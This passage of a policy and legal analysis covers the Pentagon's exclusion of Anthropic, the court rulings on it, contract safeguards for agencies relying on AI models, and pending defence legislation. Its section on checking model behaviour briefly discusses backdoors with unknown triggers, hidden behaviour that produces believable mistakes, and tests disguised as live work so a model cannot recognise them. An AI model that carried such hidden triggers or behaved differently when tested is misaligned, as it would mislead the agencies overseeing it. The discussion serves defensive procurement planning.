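Lin also considered how the government treated Anthropic afterwards, starting with Michael's "very close" email of 4 March. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies and then announced Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. On 17 April, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would work so closely with a suspected saboteur. She inferred that negotiators were trying to reach a deal while their superiors made a public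 example of the company.

The Mythos talks are weaker evidence of this than Michael's email, which concerned the same military contract. A government might want a company's help repairing software and still not want its model in a weapons system.

The timeline can't settle the question, because Anthropic's final refusal on 26 February was also a public statement of its views. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days earlier, in a private meeting, and tied it to the contract term. That supports the D.C. Circuit's view, although newspapers were already covering the dispute by then. The memorandum supports Lin's view, and the Department probably had both motives.

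When the government has mixed motives, the result can depend on who bears the burden of proof. In Lin's court, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive, and the government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. The D.C. Circuit could "discern no causal connection" between the advocacy and the exclusion, so it never required that proof from the government. Its finding is hard to reconcile with the memorandum, which lists the company's public statements as a source of risk. The majority could have more easily defended a holding that the Department would have excluded Anthropic anyway.

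The courts were also judging different actions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under section 4713. Lin's case included the President's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic, both of which affected work unrelated to national security. Measures that go so far beyond the supposed danger look more like punishment. Courts normally give the government more latitude over speech when it acts as a customer, but Lin held that these measures went beyond anything a customer does. She added that the government would have lost under the more lenient test too.

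At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, and he would not answer yes or no.

Judge Henderson did not rule on the speech claim in her dissent because she had concluded that section 4713 did not authorise the exclusion.

### How far may a ban reach?

Taken literally, Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity with Anthropic" would have forced an aircraft manufacturer to stop its marketing department from using Claude if it wanted to keep selling jets to the Air Force.

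Neither statute lets an exclusion reach a contractor's work for its other customers, because both cover only what the government buys and what goes into it. Congress went nearly that far against Huawei, but it did so through legislation, in Part B of section 889.

The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the order, and asked Lin to assume that he had not meant what he wrote. She refused because he had issued the order in unqualified terms and never withdrawn it, and because the Department could have enforced it quietly by denying new contracts to companies that disobeyed. At an earlier hearing, the government's lawyer had also declined to agree to an injunction against the order.

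The order and the designations had effects well beyond the military. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which neither designation covered. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it multiple billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and the government did not dispute that figure in California.

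| Measure | What it claimed to cover | What the law allows | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's order | All use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies | Agencies may choose other suppliers, but not to punish speech | An injunction stops agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | Nothing | Lin set it aside |
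| Section 3252 designation | National security systems, including subcontracts for them | The same, if the supplier meets the definition | Lin set it aside |
| Section 4713 exclusion | The Department's covered procurements, including subcontracts | The same, on the D.C. Circuit's reading | In force |

Lin blocked the agencies from carrying out the President's order because it was retaliatory and gave Anthropic no chance to respond. Anthropic also argued that the President lacked the power to tell agencies what to buy, but it lost on that point.

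The designation under section 3252 was always fairly narrow, and the Department's regulations exempt equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally. The exclusion under section 4713 also covers ordinary office systems, but it is still limited, since the notice Anthropic quoted in its petition to the D.C. Circuit refers to "covered procurements", which are those that already address supply chain risk. In a memorandum that sounded broader, the chief information officer told units to remove Anthropic's products from all of the Department's systems and to write the restriction into all current and future contracts. The Department can remove software from its own computers without any special power, but a contractor's duties depend on its contract.

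Even with the restriction in its contract, Larkfield could still use Claude for its airline customers and its payroll, but it may choose not to. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. For a firm of forty people, stopping may be cheaper than keeping two sets of tools and proving that nobody mixed them up. But if enough contractors stop, the lawful exclusion will have much the same effect as the ban that Hegseth had no authority to impose.

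### What remains in force

The exclusion under section 4713 still binds the Department and contractors working for it. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it in their other work. Lin's ruling does not require anyone to buy Claude, and any agency can lawfully end a contract with Anthropic for ordinary reasons.

Lin refused to delay her injunction even for a week, because the government had complied with the preliminary injunction for five months without identifying any harm. The government's appeal of the preliminary injunction was on hold because both sides had asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

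Even if the full D.C. Circuit agrees to rehear the case, the Department can keep Claude out of its contracts until the court suspends the exclusion or strikes it down.

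## Which measures short of exclusion would reduce the risks?

An agency can use its contracts to control most of the risks of relying on an AI model, if the provider is honest and the agency knows which products contain the model. Contracts are much weaker against a provider that lies, or one so far down the supply chain that the agency has never heard of it.

### Keeping the service running

An agency can require a fixed model version to prevent unwanted changes. The provider might agree to supply that version for a year and give 90 days' notice before changing or withdrawing it. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the agency can check compliance by sending the same 200 prompts every week and comparing the answers. A sudden change in the answers would suggest that someone had replaced the model or altered a filter. However, a fixed version keeps its flaws and falls behind newer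 models.

Escrow protects the buyer if a provider stops the service. A neutral company holds a copy of the model's weights and releases it to the buyer if, for example, the provider goes bankrupt or ends the contract early. Buyers of ordinary software have long used escrow for source code. For a model, the deposit must also include the software that runs it, and the buyer needs a licence to keep using the model and enough computing power to do so. Many providers would refuse, because the weights are their most valuable asset and each extra copy increases the risk of theft. Escrow also doesn't entitle the buyer to the next version.

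Ordinary contract law partly addresses the Department of War's fear that a provider might suspend service during an operation. The government's standard disputes clause requires a contractor to keep performing during a dispute. An agency could have its contractor obtain the same promise from the model provider, which could then seek damages later but could not lawfully cut off the service. A provider that ran the machines could still break this promise, so for critical systems the agency should also have the model running on machines the provider can't access.

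Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes the same fear about missile defence, that companies selling it by subscription could shut it off or restrict it. According to the article, a provision in the annual defence bill appears to rule this out by reserving the function for federal employees and the armed forces, but the bill doesn't address subscriptions for surveillance and targeting software.

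A transition period gives an agency time to move its work, but this helps only if another provider is ready to take it. A second provider is therefore the best protection against withdrawal. To keep one ready, the contractor connects its tool to another model, tests it and regularly sends it a small share of the work. Government policy now encourages the use of several providers. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, report that on 5 June President Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors. A second provider gives less protection, however, if both models run in the same cloud or refuse the same requests.

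### Checking how the model behaves

Acceptance tests are most useful when they use the agency's own past work, with known correct answers that the provider has never seen. The agency can also mix test cases into live work, which makes them harder for a model to recognise. These tests cannot rule out a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

The contract can also require the provider to list every restriction it has deliberately built in, state whether each is in the model's weights or in a filter, and report any changes. The list would cover only the restrictions the provider knows about, but it would make a dishonest provider easier to deal with, because a provider that promised a complete list and then hid a restriction would have broken its contract and acted covertly. That is close to what the exclusion statutes require, even as courts have read them more narrowly.

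An independent auditor can examine a provider's security and training records under a confidentiality agreement, so the agency doesn't need to hold the weights. The auditor depends on what the provider chooses to show, and the findings may be out of date by the next release. The Office of Rep. Taylor's *MAGA Act Report Language*, for the House's defence bill, criticises "episodic audits and point-in-time certifications" for this reason and encourages the Department to evaluate commercial services that assess contractors continuously.

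### Insulating owners and checking origin

The government has several standard agreements for American companies that do classified work and have foreign owners. If a foreign investor is entitled to a board seat but doesn't control the company, a security control agreement can keep the investor away from classified work. If the investor does control the company, a special security agreement adds government-approved outside directors, and the company may need special permission to see the most sensitive secrets. A proxy agreement transfers the owner's voting rights to American citizens and leaves the owner a say only in major decisions, such as selling the company.

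For a model provider, such an agreement would have to cover the weights and the training process as well as classified files. Otherwise the owner's engineers could keep working on the commercial model that the government version is made from. These agreements also do little about a foreign state that hosts the provider's data centre, and they cannot protect a provider from Chinese law if its staff and servers are in China.

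To check a model's origin, an agency can require a certificate that names the base model and gives the agency a right to inspect the supporting records. An inspector who looked at download logs and training checkpoints would have a good chance of finding an undisclosed base model, but this would not verify how the base model itself was trained.

### A logistics agency with one model

Suppose an agency that ships spare parts to air bases receives 2,400 written requests a day. Larkfield, this time as prime contractor, supplies a tool that matches each request to a part and drafts a shipping order for a clerk to approve. The tool relies on a single model, which Larkfield rents from a cloud reseller.

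Checking a draft takes a clerk one minute, so five clerks can do the work. Processing a request by hand takes six minutes, so without the tool the agency would need 30. At $60 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, the 25 extra clerks would cost $3 million. The tool costs $2 million, so the agency saves $1 million a year. These figures, and those in the table, are invented but plausible.

| Measure | Cost per year | Cost in time or capability | Remaining risk |
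|---|---|---|---|
| Version fixed for a year, with 90 days' notice of changes | $50,000 | The model falls up to a year behind | Flaws already in that version |
| Second model kept ready | $120,000 | 12 more wrong drafts a day while in use | A failure at the cloud reseller stops both models |
| Tests of two new versions on 3,000 past requests | $80,000 | Each upgrade arrives two weeks later | Rare faults and hidden triggers |
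| List of built-in restrictions | $10,000 | A few weeks of negotiation | Refusals the provider doesn't know about |
| Certificate of origin with a right to inspect | $50,000 | Fewer models to choose from | Training before the supplier's records begin |

Together the measures cost $310,000, almost a third of what the tool saves. The agency leaves out escrow because it has no contract with the provider and Larkfield is too small a customer to demand escrow.

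The second model is the most expensive measure, at $120,000 a year. If the provider withdrew, Larkfield would need ten working days to move the tool to another model, or one day if a second model was ready. Five clerks can process only 400 requests a day by hand, so the backlog would grow by 2,000 a day, reaching 20,000 without the second model and 2,000 with it. Once the tool was working again, clerks could clear the extra 18,000 requests in 300 hours of overtime, for $18,000, so the second model isn't worth buying on labour costs alone. It is worth buying if late parts keep aircraft on the ground, but an agency that shipped office chairs could reasonably do without it.

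Testing also detects common faults more reliably than rare ones. If the model gets 1 per cent of drafts wrong, a test on 3,000 requests measures that rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has about a one in four chance of appearing in the same test, but would appear roughly every four days in use.

The most serious remaining risk is a hidden behaviour that produces believable mistakes. For one type of aircraft, the model might choose a bolt that looks almost identical to the right one. A clerk with a minute to check the draft would probably approve it. The agency could have the second model check every order for safety-critical parts, at some extra cost, but that check would miss any mistake both models made.

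### Suppliers the agency doesn't know about

The company that runs the agency's warehouse might schedule deliveries with another firm's software, which uses the same model. If the provider withdrew the model, Larkfield could switch within a day, but the parts would still not leave the warehouse. The agency could not have negotiated with the software firm because it didn't know the firm was involved.

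Exclusion is most useful in this situation because it can bar a model from every tier of the agency's supply chain without the agency having to find each user or get the provider's consent. The ordinary alternative is to put a term in the prime contract and require contractors to pass it down, but Congress recently made that harder. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*, the defence authorisation act for 2026 limits the clauses that pass down to subcontractors when the government buys commercial products and services, and most AI models are commercial products.

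Contract terms also depend on the provider honoring them, and a provider that intended harm could sign them without meaning to comply. Thayer's objection to vendor control applies even to an honest provider, because a commander may not want to rely on the provider's promise to continue service.

Four technology associations argue at length for ordinary termination and contract clauses in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit. For more than thirty years, Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where practicable, largely on commercial terms, because this is quick and cheap. The associations argue that companies will reconsider selling to the government if a disagreement over those terms can end in exclusion. Although the associations have an interest in the outcome, the risk of exclusion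 does give companies a reason to reconsider.

The brief also gives good reason to doubt that exclusion solves the problem of the unknown supplier. Programmers use Claude to write code that becomes part of other products, and a contractor often cannot tell which lines Claude helped to write. An exclusion requires every company in the chain to remove the model but doesn't help any of them find it. The warehouse's software firm would have to find and disclose its use of the model with or without an exclusion. An agency should therefore start by requiring contractors to list the models their products depend on, which is useful even if it never excludes anyone.

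If a provider is merely difficult to deal with, a contract clause against using its model and, if necessary, termination should be enough. These measures are not enough if there is credible evidence that the provider would lie or sabotage its product, or if it could do serious harm before the agency had time to amend its contracts. Even then, the agency can limit an exclusion under section 4713 to a class of procurements, such as targeting systems, and rely on contract terms in the rest. TechNet objects in its brief that the Department instead excluded all of Anthropic's products from all of the Department's procurements.

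### Proposals to change the law

Congress has already required some of these measures. Under the 2026 act, the Department must develop a standard way to assess its AI models by June 2027 and apply it to its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the Department use it each year, so the parts tool, which five clerks use, would not qualify. Basumallik and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, point out that some of the most powerful systems may also have few users, and suggest that Congress ask how the Department will assess them. The act also requires security standards for AI contractors, covering insider threats, poisoned data and tampering.

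Attempts to limit the designation power have made little progress. On 4 March Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would have barred the Department from retaliating against developers who put safeguards on high-risk technology. The amendment failed in committee on a party-line vote, according to his office's *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Senate’s Wyden Pledges Battle Over Pentagon Ban on Anthropic* (2026) reported that Senator Ron Wyden, also a Democrat, said he would seek bipartisan support for legislation.

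Technology groups representing Google, Apple and others urged Trump to drop the designation, and a bipartisan group of former defence and intelligence officials asked Congress to investigate it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*. The D.C. Circuit lists former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, 149 former judges and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein among those who filed briefs for Anthropic. Thayer filed the only brief for the Department. After the ruling, CCIA's *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026) called on officials to use designations "with discretion and proper procedure".

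Several Democratic senators have tried to write limits on military AI into law, so that the limits don't depend on a vendor's terms. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill from March would restrict autonomous weapons. It would also ban the Department from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct domestic mass surveillance, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a similar bill in June. If Congress banned mass surveillance by AI, a contract for "all lawful uses" would no longer permit it, and a provider would have less need for its own term forbidding it.

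Some of these ideas reached the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, Slotkin said she expected her proposal to be in the bill's base text, which she took as a sign of bipartisan agreement. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that an amendment from Senator Mark Kelly would write into law Directive 3000.09, the Department's policy on human oversight of autonomous weapons. The committee approved the bill 18 to 9. Slotkin and Kelly voted against it, citing its $1.15 trillion budget.

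The directive is weaker than Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues explain that it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can meet by assessing the situation and then deploying a weapon that operates by itself. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons. A provider that objected to them would still need its own contract term, so the same dispute could recur.

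The defence bills may also change the supply chain rules. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has sections on competition in AI procurement, alternative models on the Department's generative AI platform and a bill of materials for AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in the version a House committee reported in June, has sections on changing the Federal Acquisition Security Council and on the Council's exclusion orders for designated Chinese military companies. Both bills include a section called "Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk". Section 3252 has the same title, so Congress may be planning to amend it.

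The full House had passed its bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). A Senate vote to begin debate failed in July despite a 50–46 majority (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In mid-November, Democrats were still trying to remove an unrelated measure on technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, 2026).
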